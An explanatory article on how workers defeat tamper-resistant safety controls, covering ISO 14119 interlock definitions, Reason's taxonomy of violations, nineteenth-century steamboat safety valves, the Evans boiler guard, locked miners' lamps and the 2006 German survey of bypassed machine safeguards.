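# How Users and Workers Defeat Tamper-Resistant Safety Controls

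## What counts as defeating a tamper-resistant safety control?

A tamper-resistant safety control is a device or setting that limits harm and that the people who work with it cannot easily alter or switch off. Engineers have fitted such controls to steam boilers, miners' lamps, factory machines, hospital computers, cars and medicine packages, and AI developers now build comparable limits into their products. People still disable these controls or find ways around them, often during ordinary work. Safety engineers call this defeat, and psychologists treat it as one form of violation, a deliberate departure from a safety rule.

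### One guarded machine

A power saw may run inside a steel housing with a door through which the operator loads material and clears out waste. Opening the door stops the blade. The housing and its door form a guard, and the mechanism that links the door to the blade is an interlock, a safeguard that lets a machine run only while some condition holds (here, a closed door). A safeguard is any device or rule that prevents or limits harm. The current edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for interlocks on guards, ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery* (2024), gives two-hand controls and pressure-sensitive devices as further examples of safeguards. An instruction never to reach past the blade is also a safeguard, though a weaker one.

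The interlock on the saw has a position switch on the frame and an actuator on the door. The actuator may be a shaped metal tongue, a magnet or a radio tag. When the door closes, the actuator reaches the switch, which signals to the machine's control system that the blade may turn. When the door opens, the signal changes and the control system stops the blade. Many of the ways people defeat interlocks depend on the fact that the switch responds only to the actuator, not to the door itself or to a hand inside the housing.

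A blade also takes time to stop. For a door that the operator can open at any moment, the previous edition of the standard (ISO, 2013) required the machine to stop before a person could reach the danger. If the blade takes longer than that, a guard-locking device has to hold the door shut until the danger has passed, so the operator has to wait.

An interlock is tamper-resistant if altering or disabling it takes unusual effort, tools, knowledge or authority. Tamper resistance is a matter of degree, and ISO grades one part of it, the coding that matches an actuator to its switch, by the number of possible variations. Low-level coding allows up to nine, medium-level coding 10 to 1,000, and high-level coding more than 1,000. With high-level coding, an actuator from a neighboring machine will probably not work.

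Tamper-evident means that interference leaves a trace, whether or not anything prevents it. A paper seal over the switch wouldn't stop anyone, but a supervisor could see that someone had torn it. A device can be both tamper-evident and tamper-resistant. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes equipment for guarding cryptographic keys as "tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant".

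Some people have good reason to get past a safeguard. An override is an authorised suspension of one, normally with a time limit and a record. ISO also describes releases that designers can build into a locked guard:

- an escape release, for a person shut inside
- an emergency release, which a rescuer or firefighter can work from outside without tools
- an auxiliary release, which takes a tool or a key and is there in case the lock fails

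Using any of these for its purpose defeats nothing. Using the auxiliary key at the end of every cut, to save the wait, does.

A workaround is an unofficial way of getting a task done when something blocks the official way or makes it too slow. Many workarounds involve defeating a safety control, but some do not. An operator who gives up on a saw and cuts the piece by hand has worked around the machine without defeating its interlock, although the hand tool may be more dangerous.

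### The definition in ISO 14119

ISO defines defeat as a "reasonably foreseeable action, either manually or by using readily available objects", that disables or bypasses the interlock. The action must also result in someone using the machine "in a manner not intended by the designer" or without the protection it needs.

According to the notes to the definition, foreseeable defeat includes removing a switch or an actuator with the machine's own tools or with common ones such as screwdrivers and pliers. It also includes working the switch with a substitute object, such as a screw, needle, coin, adhesive tape or string. Spare actuators count as readily available, as do uncontrolled spare and master keys in systems where a key has to move from one lock to another before a door will open.

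The words "reasonably foreseeable" put part of the responsibility on the designer. ISO wrote the standard for designers, and a designer whose switch can be defeated with a coin should have foreseen that someone might try it. ISO (2007) was already advising designers, in an amendment, to remove the foreseeable reason for attempting defeat.

The definition is narrower than in the previous edition, where ISO defined two separate terms. "Defeat" meant any action that disabled or bypassed an interlock with the same result, and "defeat in a reasonably foreseeable manner" meant doing so by hand or with readily available objects. In 2024 ISO merged the two under the narrower meaning. A specialist who rewrites the saw's control program so that it ignores the door would have defeated the interlock under the 2013 wording but, strictly read, not under the current one. The narrower meaning is sensible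 in a standard for designers, since nobody can design against every conceivable expert, but the older, broader meaning is more useful for studying what people actually do.

Neither edition of the ISO standard mentions permission in its definition, so the definition still applies when a foreman tells the operator to tape over the switch. Outside machinery, the word needs a slightly different sense. To defeat a safeguard is to make it ineffective without authority, by disabling it, giving it false input or bypassing it. "Without authority" distinguishes defeat from override, and people argue about it because a foreman's approval looks like authority. That approval is not an override if the foreman has no right to suspend the safeguard. The lack of any time limit or record strongly suggests that nobody intended it as an override.

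### Five types of defeat

The methods vary from trade to trade, but nearly all of them belong to one of five types. On the saw they would look like this:

- Giving the device a false signal: a spare actuator at the switch registers a closed door while the door stands open.
- Holding or removing the device: an operator wedges the door lock so that it never engages.
- Changing its settings: a technician raises the speed limit that applies when the door is open for adjustments.
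- Borrowing someone's authority: an operator runs the saw in maintenance mode on a supervisor's key.
- Using a route the device does not cover: an operator reaches the blade through a gap beside the door.

A single act can belong to two types. Someone who takes the actuator off the door and leaves it at the switch has both removed a part and created a false signal. Dixon (2023), in *Are your safety engineering practices really safe?*, reports often seeing guards defeated with a removed actuator. She works for Euchner, which makes interlocks, so her article is better evidence of what happens than of how common it is. She also gives examples of uncovered routes. Horizontal mesh on the outside of a fence gives climbers a foothold, and a gap of 180 millimetres, which she gives as the usual maximum for perimeter guarding, is often still wide enough to let a person in.

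The types matter because they leave different evidence. Anyone who looks can see that a switch is missing. A false signal is harder to notice because the control system receives the same signal it would from a closed door. When someone gets around an interlock with a borrowed key or through an uncovered gap, the interlock still works, so an inspector who tests only the device will pass it.

ISO's definition fits some of the five types better than others. Removal, substitute objects and loose master keys appear by name in its notes. Climbing a fence arguably counts as bypassing the interlock on the gate. Changing a software setting fits the definition worst, but it matters most when the safeguard is a line in a configuration file.

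### Error, violation and sabotage

Accident reports tend to attribute a defeated safeguard to "human error", which is usually the wrong description. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of psychologist James Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, sorts errors by intention. A slip is doing something other than what you intended, a lapse is forgetting a step, and a mistake is carrying out an inadequate plan as intended. An operator who forgets to refit a guard after cleaning has had a lapse, but one who leaves it off because it slows the work has chosen to do so.

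Reason called that something else a violation. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the book, he describes violations as usually "deliberate but non-malevolent deviations" from safety rules. The person means to break the rule but not to cause the harm. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 first drew him to the subject. The operators there made one serious slip, letting the reactor's power fall below the level they needed. Then they deliberately shut down one safety system after another to finish testing an electrical device. The device was itself a safety measure, meant to power the emergency cooling pumps for the two to three minutes until the standby diesel generators could take over.

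Some statistical evidence supports treating errors and violations as separate. Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, surveyed more than 1,600 drivers and obtained results consistent with an earlier study that had sorted bad driving into lapses, errors and violations. Reason adds that error rates change little with age or sex, whereas young men are the most likely to break rules. Much of this evidence is self-reported, and speeding is only loosely comparable to a machinist taping a switch, but the distinction seems sound. It matters in practice because better button labels will not stop someone who already knows what each button does.

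Defeating a control takes a deliberate act, so it is almost never an error. It is also rarely sabotage. Reason lists twelve varieties of behaviour towards rules, with sabotage as a separate category for people who break a rule in order to do damage. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counts short cuts and workarounds as violations, but says they are rarely malicious and usually result from wanting to get the job done efficiently. That is a general judgement and not a count, but research on interlocks is consistent with it. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, a small study of computer-controlled machine tools, linked defeat to setting up, proving, removing metal chips and taking off rough edges, all ordinary parts of the job.

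Sometimes workers cannot do the job within the rules. Reason's example comes from British Rail, which prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed one set up against another. On some wagons the coupling shackle was too short to connect except when the buffers met and compressed, so a shunter had to stand between the wagons to join them. Shunters who had done this out of necessity often found it easier in general and made it a habit, and in the last years before 1994 a number of them died each year between the buffers. Reason observes that the violation alone need not hurt anyone, but it removes the margin for error, so a mistake made during it can be fatal.

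He also reports a test of two models of rule-breaking on 182 operators of a North Sea platform. The first was based on the assumption that people are bad and lazy, and comply only under supervision and the threat of punishment. It explained 20 per cent of the variation in violations. The second used four factors: whether the person expected to violate, whether a better way of working was open to them, how competent they felt, and how well someone had planned the work. It explained 64 per cent, and adding the first model raised this only to 67. The comparison probably overstates the second model's advantage, because expecting to break a rule is very close to what the model is meant to predict. Even so, the first model's low figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that rule-breakers are mostly shirkers.

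HSE warns that investigators often take a mistake for a violation when nobody had taught the worker the safe procedure. A violation can also be the right thing to do. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in July 1988, the emergency procedure sent people to the galley, directly in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who complied died. Reason notes that the survivors included divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down to the bottom of the platform. Calling an act "defeat" therefore doesn't settle whether it was justified.

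### Three questions to ask of any case

The type of defeat and the state of mind behind it are only a small part of what determines whether a case is serious and who could prevent it. It also helps to know who set the control, who defeats it, and who is harmed if it fails.

Who may suspend a control depends on who set it. An employer can authorise an exception to its own rule, but it is much less clear that it can authorise one to a safeguard that the manufacturer built in or the law requires. At Chernobyl, the test plan included disconnecting the emergency core cooling system, which made this look like an authorised override, but Reason still counts it as a violation.

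Defeating a control often involves more than one person. The shunter stepped between the wagons, but other people had supplied the short shackle and written a rule that did not account for it. At Chernobyl, the operators disconnected more safety systems so that visiting engineers could repeat their test.

Who would be harmed affects both the temptation to defeat a control and the case for a lock. In Reason's balance sheet of violating, benefits such as saved time are immediate, while drawbacks such as an accident seem remote. The drawbacks presumably seem even more remote when someone else would suffer them. The shunters risked mainly their own lives. An operator at an unguarded saw can also endanger people nearby, because guards keep flying material in as well as keeping hands out. In a prosecution described by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, a machine running without its guards flung out pieces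 of metal. With the guards in place, it could have turned at no more than 50 revolutions a minute, too slowly to throw metal at the operator or anyone nearby.

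## What happened when boilers and miners' lamps were locked against their operators?

Nineteenth-century engineers and lawmakers locked the safety valves on steam boilers and the lamps that miners carried into gassy coal seams to stop operators from tampering with them. The operators had reason to object, since a boiler operator lost steam whenever the valve opened and a miner lost light to the metal gauze around his flame. But either could kill dozens of other people by disabling the safeguard.

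### Why crews held safety valves down

A safety valve is a plug over a hole in the boiler. A weight or spring holds the plug down, and the valve opens when the steam's upward force, which is its pressure multiplied by the plug's area, exceeds that load. A load of 200 pounds on a plug of 4 square inches keeps the valve shut until the steam reaches 50 pounds per square inch (psi). Many valves applied the load through a lever. With ten-to-one leverage, a 20-pound weight supplies the 200 pounds, and another 5 pounds on the end of the lever raises the opening pressure from 50 to 62.5 psi.

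Locomotives used a spring balance instead of a weight to hold the safety valve shut. *The steam engine*, a nineteenth-century treatise, explains that the valve was imprecise even when nobody had tampered with it. As the plug rose, the lever compressed the spring further and pressed harder on the plug, so the boiler could run as much as 10 psi above the pressure on the balance.

Steam that escaped through the safety valve did no work, so crews had a reason to keep the valve shut. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a history thesis that draws heavily on government letters, describes an 1843 petition to Congress from steamboat engineers in Cincinnati. The petitioners complained that on the Ohio and Mississippi, captains who had bought their posts for a few hundred dollars taught inexperienced engineers to keep the boiler water low. When the valve blew, the captains told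 them to weigh it down and work the steam through the engine. The petitioners had a motive to exaggerate because they wanted untrained rivals out of the trade, but locomotive crews also sometimes adjusted their valves to get more power, according to the Science Museum's *Safety valve*.

Some of the men who hung weights on the valve lever didn't know how much pressure they were adding. W. W. Guthrie, an experienced steamboat engineer who became an inspector, wrote in 1853 that not one engineer in twenty could work out the steam pressure from the valve and its lever. Adding the weight was a violation in Reason's sense because it was deliberate. If the man also misjudged how much pressure the boiler could stand, he was making a mistake as well.

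Congress had already tried punishment. Its steamboat law of 1838 made an explosion evidence of negligence, and a negligent engineer faced up to ten years of hard labour. Seven boiler explosions still killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress replaced that law, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Nobody knows how many of the seven involved an overloaded valve, but the threat of prison probably does little to deter a man who already risks his life if the boiler bursts. After a boiler flue collapsed on the steamboat Reindeer in 1854 and killed 38 people, inspectors blamed the engineer and revoked his licence, but he died before anyone could prosecute him.

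### The lock-up valve and the Act of 1852

An alternative to punishing the crew was to put a safety valve out of their reach. *The steam engine* describes a locomotive with two safety valves. The driver could reach the first, which had a lever and a spring balance. The second, the lock-up valve, was enclosed in a case. A stack of small curved springs pressed on its plug, and a screw above them set the load, but nobody could turn the screw once the case was on.

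The builder set the lock-up valve to open slightly above the ordinary working pressure of 50 psi, so it stayed shut in normal running and did not hinder the driver. The driver could still adjust the other valve, but tightening it now gained him little because the locked valve would soon open.

American law was slow to require locked safety valves. The law usually called the Steamboat Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in August 1852, allowed them but did not require them. Under its ninth section, inspectors had to check that each boiler had enough safety valves in good working order, and they could put one valve beyond the crew's control "if necessary in the opinion of the inspectors." Their certificate had to state whether they had done so and how they had secured the valve. Anyone who intentionally loaded or obstructed a safety valve, or hindered a device that gave warning of danger, would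 forfeit 200 dollars and could be imprisoned for up to 18 months, even if they had acted under orders.

Boat crews openly opposed the new steamboat law. Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported that captains, pilots and engineers had signed a petition because most boats had not yet obtained the lifeboats and extra safety valves they needed. The magazine's view was that the real aim was repeal. Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* reported a concession from Congress, a joint resolution that let inspectors excuse certain boats for ninety days from 1 January 1853.

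The U.S. Congress made the locked valve compulsory fourteen years after the 1852 Act. *An Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers* (1866) required every steamer to carry at least one additional safety valve, loaded to no more than 2 psi above the permitted working pressure. The inspector had to secure it against everyone who managed the vessel or its machinery. Congress presumably thought that leaving the choice to inspectors had not worked, although the text gives no reasons.

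### Ramsbottom's two valves

John Ramsbottom's valve of 1856 resisted tampering without a locked case. It had two plugs under a single lever. In the usual arrangement, a spring pulled the lever down midway between the plugs, and one end of the lever stuck out towards the driver. Suppose each plug has an area of 4 square inches, the plugs are 12 inches apart and the spring pulls with a force of 400 pounds.

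1. The spring's pull divides equally. Each plug carries 200 pounds and opens at 50 psi.
2. The driver, wanting more pressure, pushes down with 40 pounds on the end of the lever, 24 inches beyond the nearer plug.
3. The nearer plug acts as a pivot, like the middle of a seesaw. The load on it rises to 320 pounds, enough to keep it shut up to 80 psi.
4. The far end of the lever tends to rise, which takes 80 pounds off the farther plug (40 × 24 ÷ 12). That plug now carries only 120 pounds and opens at 30 psi.

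The driver wanted more than 50 psi, but pushing the lever down keeps the boiler from getting past 30. Pulling it up also fails, because that takes load off the nearer plug. In general, a downward force *F* at a distance *e* beyond the nearer plug reduces the load on the farther one by *F* × *e* ÷ *s*, where *s* is the distance between the plugs, so with a longer handle the same push makes the valve open at a lower pressure.

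This design works only against force on the projecting end. Tightening the central spring would load both plugs and raise the pressure limit, so the protection also depended on the crew not being able to adjust the spring readily. The valve is more accurately described as tamper-resistant than "tamper proof", the Science Museum's term.

### The Evans safety guard

Neither a lock-up valve nor a Ramsbottom valve protects a boiler against low water. Fire gases passed through a steamboat's boiler in iron pipes called flues, and the surrounding water kept the iron cool. If the water fell below the top of a flue, the iron could overheat and give way at a moderate steam pressure, with every safety valve still shut.

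Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh engineer, worked for almost twenty years on a heat-triggered safety guard for boilers, which he perfected in 1850. A closed tube reached down to the flue and held a fusible alloy, a mixture of metals (usually tin, lead and bismuth) made to melt at a chosen temperature. While solid, the alloy held a spindle in place. When the alloy melted, the spindle turned and set off the alarm, and some versions also put out the fire. The engineer running the boiler could reset the guard once the alloy had hardened.

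Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain and later an inspector, saw the guard respond to both high pressure and low water. It went off at 150 psi when the boiler had plenty of water, and on another occasion at no more than 50 psi when the water had sunk below the flues.

Evans called his guard a friend to the engineer, but it was also meant as a safeguard against him. It worked without relying on his judgement, and he could not set it by eye as he could a lever and weight. According to Bernhardt, Evans had sold only about 125 guards before the 1852 Act, and engineers were already disabling them.

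The Act improved the prospects of Evans's guard without mentioning it. Congress required fusible alloy to be placed on the flues of high-pressure boilers "in a suitable manner". William Gouge, an official at the Treasury, which oversaw the steamboat inspectors, had read Evans's treatise and decided that the only suitable manner was to enclose the alloy in a cup, which kept the steam from pressing on it. Steam pressing directly on a plug of alloy squeezed out the tin and bismuth and left the lead, which would not melt below about 600 degrees Fahrenheit. In April 1854 the Treasury persuaded the supervising inspectors, the nine officials who ran the inspection districts, to adopt a rule requiring the alloy to be enclosed. The rule did not name Evans, but he held a patent on the method.

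Hundreds of boats carried the guard by 1855, and Bernhardt estimates that 300 to 400 did by 1856, about half the steamboats on the western rivers. He bases this on shipments of government alloy, counting one piece for each guard. His boat count may be too high, because the Act required alloy on every high-pressure boiler and a boat could have several. The Knoxville, which blew up at New Orleans in 1850, had four boilers.

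### Were the engineers right that it worked badly?

The engineers' objections were partly about money and status. Owners disliked the expense, and St. Louis inspectors feared that Evans would sell poor instruments and charge twenty dollars to replace each one. Engineers worried that a patent monopoly would discourage other inventions, and that a self-acting device would let owners hire less skilled men at lower wages. These concerns would have applied even to a guard that worked perfectly. But the engineers also said that the guard went off when it should not and might fail to go off when it should. The Treasury's own experiments largely support them on this.

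The weakness was the alloy. One mixture of tin and lead melts all at once, but most others turn mushy first and may stay that way over dozens of degrees, and the spindle can start to turn anywhere in that range. The Washington Navy Yard tried to make alloys for the Treasury, but their melting points varied by the equivalent of up to 40 psi. Gouge had meanwhile tried to buy alloy from Evans, who asked for a salary of $1,500 a year plus expenses. Gouge refused, and Evans died in the autumn of 1854.

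James Booth, a chemist at the US Mint in Philadelphia, took over the work. He found that seven parts of tin to four of lead gave the sharpest melting point. Other mixtures could be reliable at lower pressures, but boilers working above 130 psi needed alloys with higher melting points, and those stayed partly melted over a wider range of temperatures. Two that he tried each had a melting point that was uncertain over a range of 65 degrees Fahrenheit, equivalent to about 100 psi, which he said would make the alloy "absolutely valueless". The published tables he used to convert temperature into steam pressure disagreed with each other by 10 to 20 psi. The table of melting points he finished in early 1855 stopped at 110 psi, but the boilers that most worried the Treasury ran at 130 to 160 psi.

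Booth and Gouge were worried enough to consider taking Evans's secret. In September 1854 Gouge wrote a letter marked "PRIVATE", proposing that an inspector get some of Evans's alloy without saying why, so that Booth could analyse it. Bernhardt found no record of whether anyone carried out the plan.

Engineers reported similar trouble on the rivers. James McCord, an inspector at St. Louis, collected evidence from some 80 boats on which the alloy had melted 10 to 30 psi away from its marked pressure. Gouge replied that McCord had misunderstood the device, because the alloy responded to heat and so should melt at a lower pressure when the water was low. This may explain some of McCord's cases, but it cannot explain Booth's laboratory results, where low water was not an issue, or an 1856 steamboat trial in which alloys marked 140 and 150 psi melted at least 10 to 15 degrees too hot. An alloy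 that melts too hot gives a late warning, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

The false alarms probably had a different cause. Bernhardt suggests that owners were fitting Booth's low-pressure alloys to higher-pressure boilers because Booth could not supply reliable alloys for those pressures. An engineer with such a guard would repeatedly lose steam even when his boiler was working normally.

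So the engineers were right about high-pressure boilers, at least with government alloy. They were less convincing in claiming that sober, skilled men with ordinary valves and gauges would be enough, because the same associations had complained for years that many engineers were neither sober nor skilled. Evans's own alloy may have been better. His treatise reports that it performed well in trials on twelve steamers at Pittsburgh, though he was selling the device. Booth came to doubt that Evans had ever made a reliable alloy for high pressures, but he still urged the Treasury not to abandon the guard.

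### Tampering and open opposition

Some engineers defeated the guard in secret. As early as May 1850, a Pittsburgh newspaper recommended it on the condition that nobody chained it down or plugged it up. By 1854 an inspector in New Orleans had revoked twelve engineers' licences in a year, mostly for loading safety valves or fastening down guards and other devices. Gouge knew of four boilers fitted with the guard that had exploded by 1856, and he blamed tampering for two of the explosions. After the steamboat Panola exploded in 1859, its engineer pleaded guilty in a case that involved tampering and paid 200 dollars, the sum set in the Act. The alloy may also have been at fault in that case, because investigators found that the ladles used to pour it had altered its melting point.

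These cases show that tampering happened, but not how common it was. Explosions also destroyed evidence. The Princess blew up in February 1859 with large guards on all her boilers. Haldeman guessed that someone had tied them down, but the wreckage was too damaged for inspectors to tell. A grand jury blamed low water and noted that the guards had twice worked, letting off steam under the same second engineer.

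Much of the opposition was public. In 1854, engineers and other citizens in Pittsburgh and Cincinnati petitioned Congress to buy Evans's patent and make the invention free to all. That autumn the St. Louis engineers' association, speaking for 280 members, sent a detailed report on why such alloys melt unpredictably. The engineers asked that, if Congress insisted on the alloys, they be uniform and engineers be free to design their own devices to hold them. These requests suggest that the engineers wanted a better guard and did not intend only to tie it down.

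Inspectors also resisted the 1854 rule by not enforcing it. Of the western ports, only Pittsburgh and Cincinnati began applying it properly. Evans's widow Jane, who had taken over his business, complained in 1855 that inspectors were certifying boats without suitable alloy and that this had cost her at least 2,000 dollars. Many local inspectors were former engineers who shared the outlook of the men they supervised, which made this resistance harder to deal with than a wired-down spindle. In 1859 an engineer swore that the supervising inspector at St. Louis, Charles Ross, had advised filling a troublesome guard with lead. Ross denied remembering this, and the engineer may have been retaliating for Ross's action against a colleague. But Ross admitted that he thought the guards useless.

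The Treasury could dismiss inspectors but had little other power over them. In December 1859 Treasury Secretary Howell Cobb wrote that there would be "anarchy" if each officer enforced only the laws he found expedient. The inspectors replied that they respected the law, and several added that the alloys did not work. Booth had received very few orders since early 1857, and by the early 1860s the guard had fallen out of use.

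Congress still required fusible alloy on the flues in 1866, and a revised law did not allow tin plugs instead until 1871. The 1866 Act did address the problem of sympathetic inspectors by making it a misdemeanour for a member of any association of steamboat engineers, pilots, masters or owners to serve as an inspector.

### The locked miner's lamp

Coal mines gave off firedamp, mostly methane, which exploded when it met a flame. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy found that wire gauze around a lamp's flame could stop it from igniting the gas outside. Air and gas passed through the mesh, but the metal absorbed too much heat for the flame to spread. *Safety Underground* (James, 2015), a lecture on the lamp's history, quotes Davy comparing the caged flame to a bird.

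The gauze also blocked much of the light. The trade journal The Engineer, in a later account of its May 1866 report, says its journalists went down several mines and found the Davy lamp's light very poor. After some hours underground, coal dust clogged the gauze and the light almost disappeared. Colliers complained and wondered why nobody had improved the lamp. The reporter pointed out that most accidents came from falls of rock and coal, which are harder to see coming in dim light. So a miner who wanted a brighter flame might have been thinking of his safety as well as his output.

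Miners could open their lamps, so makers added locks. The simplest needed a key to turn a bolt or screw, so they worked only if miners could not get keys. Some lamps had a lead plug that staff stamped before the shift. A miner could cut the lead but could not easily replace the stamp, so the plug was tamper-evident. Magnetic locks opened only with a strong magnet, which miners did not carry. Adams's *Humphry Davy and the Murder Lamp* includes these locks among the features of the classic lamp. Other makers connected the lock to the wick, so that unscrewing the lamp put out the flame.

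With this last kind of lock, a miner who opened his lamp lost his light, much as a driver who pressed on the lever of Ramsbottom's valve lost steam. The miner could still defeat the lock by relighting the wick, but he needed a match and not just a bare hand or a copied key.

A lock on a safety lamp cannot stop someone from bringing a candle into the mine. In September 1844 an explosion at Haswell colliery in County Durham killed 95 men and boys, and the government sent the scientist Michael Faraday to help the inquest. While touring the pit, he found that he was sitting on a bag of gunpowder while somebody was using a naked candle. Haswell was a modern mine, and safety lamps had existed for nearly thirty years. James says that the lax procedures appalled Faraday, although he agreed with the jury that the explosion was an accident. Faraday and the geologist Charles Lyell recommended conduits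 to draw off the gas and better education for miners. A dispute over the cost followed, and the government presented their report to Parliament on the day of a controversial debate on another subject, which drew attention away from it.

Better lamps existed, such as the Mueseler, a Belgian design in use by 1840 that had a glass cylinder around the flame. According to The Engineer, it gave as much light as two Davy lamps and burned less oil. It went out when firedamp entered, which both warned the miner and removed the danger. But it was heavier, and it also went out if he tilted it or met a rising current of air, as he might on a ladder. Belgian collieries still generally used it. British inventors had also improved the lamp, but according to the journal, mine owners had given them little encouragement.

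The Royal Commission on Accidents in Mines, which sat from 1879 to 1886, experimented with more than 250 lamps and found that many were unsafe even when nobody had opened them, as the Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp* explains. Mines had begun to use faster ventilation to clear out gas. In an explosive current of more than 1,000 feet per minute (about 11 miles per hour), many types failed to contain the flame. The old Davy lamp was insecure unless a glass shield or case enclosed it, so a miner who never touched the lock could still cause an explosion with an unshielded one. Many of the lamps tested also gave little light or went out too easily.

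### What the lock cost the operator, and what changed the outcome

The lock-up valve placed almost no burden on a careful engineer, since it opened only above the pressure he was allowed to use and he could still adjust his ordinary valve. With the Evans guard, he lost steam whenever the alloy melted too soon, and he thought the device threatened his wages and standing as well. The miner's burden was the most regular, because the lamp's gauze blocked some of his light throughout every shift. If the burden on operators alone explained tampering, they should have tampered least with the lock-up valve and most with the lamp. No count of tampering exists to test this, but crews had a reason to interfere with a badly calibrated guard even if they never meant to exceed the legal pressure.

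The figures on explosions are too crude to show whether the guard saved lives. Gouge wrote in 1856 that only four of the hundreds of boilers with guards had blown up. Ross wrote in 1859 that every high-pressure passenger boiler to explode in the West in the previous four years had carried a guard, and that none of the guards had given the alarm. Each man chose a figure that suited him, and neither compared the rate of explosions on boats with and without guards. Perhaps half the western boats had guards, so Ross's claim would be striking if he had counted correctly.

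The case for the safety lamp is stronger. In the coalfield of north-east England, deaths per million tons of coal had been rising steeply before 1815. James reports that they then fell just as steeply and kept falling gradually, except in 1844, the year of the Haswell colliery explosion. Other changes in mining may have contributed, and deaths per ton also fall when miners dig more coal. The lamp encouraged this by making deeper, gassier seams workable. The decline began with Davy's lamp, so it is evidence for the lamp's gauze rather than for any particular lock.

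Rules alone worked poorly. The threat of hard labour after 1838 did not end boiler explosions, and the Treasury could not make its own inspectors enforce the alloy rule. Ramsbottom's lever did not require an inspector to watch the driver, and a self-extinguishing lamp did not require anyone to search miners for keys. With both designs, the obvious way of cheating gave the operator less of what he wanted. Tying down the Evans guard, by contrast, kept the steam in, as the engineer wanted.

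## How are machine safeguards defeated, how often, and for what gain?

Nobody counted how many steamboat engineers tied down their boiler guards. For factory machines, German accident insurers have twice asked people in industry how common it is to defeat safeguards. The first time, they also had inspectors record how workers did it and what they gained.

### The HVBG study of 2006

HVBG, the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers that later became part of DGUV (German Social Accident Insurance), published the first study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). The study used two questionnaires. In one, people who knew metalworking firms gave their general impressions. In the other, inspectors described particular cases they had come across.

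The researchers needed questionnaires because accident records had no code for a defeated safeguard. The closest category covered operators who reached into a machine or came too close while running it. According to the full German text, published by DGUV, this category included 62,080 accidents for 1996 to 2000, about 9 per cent of all workplace accidents on machines. Defeated safeguards cannot explain all of those, and they probably caused some accidents in other categories. The researchers also considered inspecting every firm, but the metalworking insurers alone had about 133,000 members, and inspectors would have had to see the machines as workers normally ran them.

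The estimate of how common defeat is comes from the general questionnaire, which people filled in during the spring and summer of 2004, many of them while attending courses at the insurers' training centres. HVBG received 940 completed forms, about 65 per cent of them from inspectors or safety specialists and the rest from other employees and managers on the courses. Accounts of the study usually mention about 1,000 experts, which rounds the number up and counts every respondent as an expert. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), by three of the researchers, refers to more than 1,000 experts, presumably because it adds the 202 case reports.

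The questionnaire, reproduced in an appendix from DGUV, asked respondents what percentage of the safeguards on machines they thought were permanently defeated and what percentage temporarily. The average answers were 14.1 and 22.7 per cent, a total of just under 37 per cent.

### Safeguards or machines?

The 37 per cent is therefore a share of safeguards, not of machines. HVBG's own press release, on DGUV's website, wrongly stated that at least 37 per cent of all stationary industrial machines were affected. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body that works on safety standards, gives the figure correctly.

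The share of safeguards defeated and the share of machines affected can differ widely. Suppose a workshop has ten machines with four safeguards each, and workers have defeated 15 of the 40 safeguards, or 37.5 per cent. Those 15 could all be on four machines or spread across all ten, so the share of machines affected could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. "At least 37%" of machines would be a fair inference if every machine had the same number of safeguards, but in practice the number varies, and the questionnaire did not ask about machines.

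The answers behind the figure varied widely, with standard deviations of 14.5 percentage points for permanent defeat and 20 for temporary. Inspectors' averages for the two types add up to 38 per cent, and those of the firms' own safety specialists to 32. Either group could be closer to the truth. Specialists know the machines better but are partly responsible for them, while inspectors see many firms briefly and may remember the bad ones.

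With 940 forms, the standard error of each average is under one percentage point, but that only shows how precisely the survey measured opinion. If most respondents guessed too high, surveying another thousand like them would not correct the error. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes the study's aim as a "rough estimate" and its result as a "valid estimate", but "rough estimate" is the better description of the result.

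Respondents also attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to defeat, and these answers varied even more. The appendix shows that the estimated share of firms that tolerate defeat was 34 per cent. A labelling mistake in the table in the article by Lüken and colleagues makes this figure look like a second estimate of the share of accidents caused by defeat.

### What inspectors found on 202 machines

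The case reports are better evidence of how people defeat safeguards, because each one concerns a real machine. An inspector filled in a report form after finding a defeated safeguard or after a worker pointed one out. Since every machine in the sample had a defeated safeguard, the reports cannot show how common defeat is. They probably also undercount software changes, which an inspector walking past cannot see. Inspectors completed only about 31 per cent of the forms on the spot.

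According to DGUV, workers most often defeated safeguards by giving the control system a false signal, using a detached actuator or a bridge across the switch, or by removing the switch altogether. Electromechanical position switches, the kind on the door of the saw described earlier, accounted for 117 of the 279 defeated safeguards, and contactless switches for only two. Nobody recorded how many of each kind the firms had, so these counts don't prove that contactless switches are harder to defeat.

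Defeating the safeguards took little effort. In about three-quarters of the cases nobody had to make or buy anything, and setting up the defeat took 12 minutes on average. In 90 per cent of cases the worker could quickly undo it, which would make it easier to hide from an inspector.

The machines were not especially old either, as 58 per cent of those with a known age dated from 1995 or later. About half of the 202 machines carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service or installation technicians had shown the firm how to defeat the safeguard, and ten machines had arrived with the means to do it, such as a key or a code.

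In 69 per cent of cases, workers who had defeated a safeguard for a job had not restored it when the machine returned to automatic running. Some safeguards that people call temporarily defeated may therefore be out of action for much longer than the task requires.

Researchers at Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory found much the same methods in the HSE study of computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools. Workers most often put a substitute key in the switch. Others removed the switch or its actuator, or took the guarding off completely. The study doesn't give the percentage of machines with defeated safeguards, but HSE reports that managers, supervisors and operatives all regarded defeat as normal. It also reports that defeat was common on semi-CNC machines, which combine computer control with manual operation.

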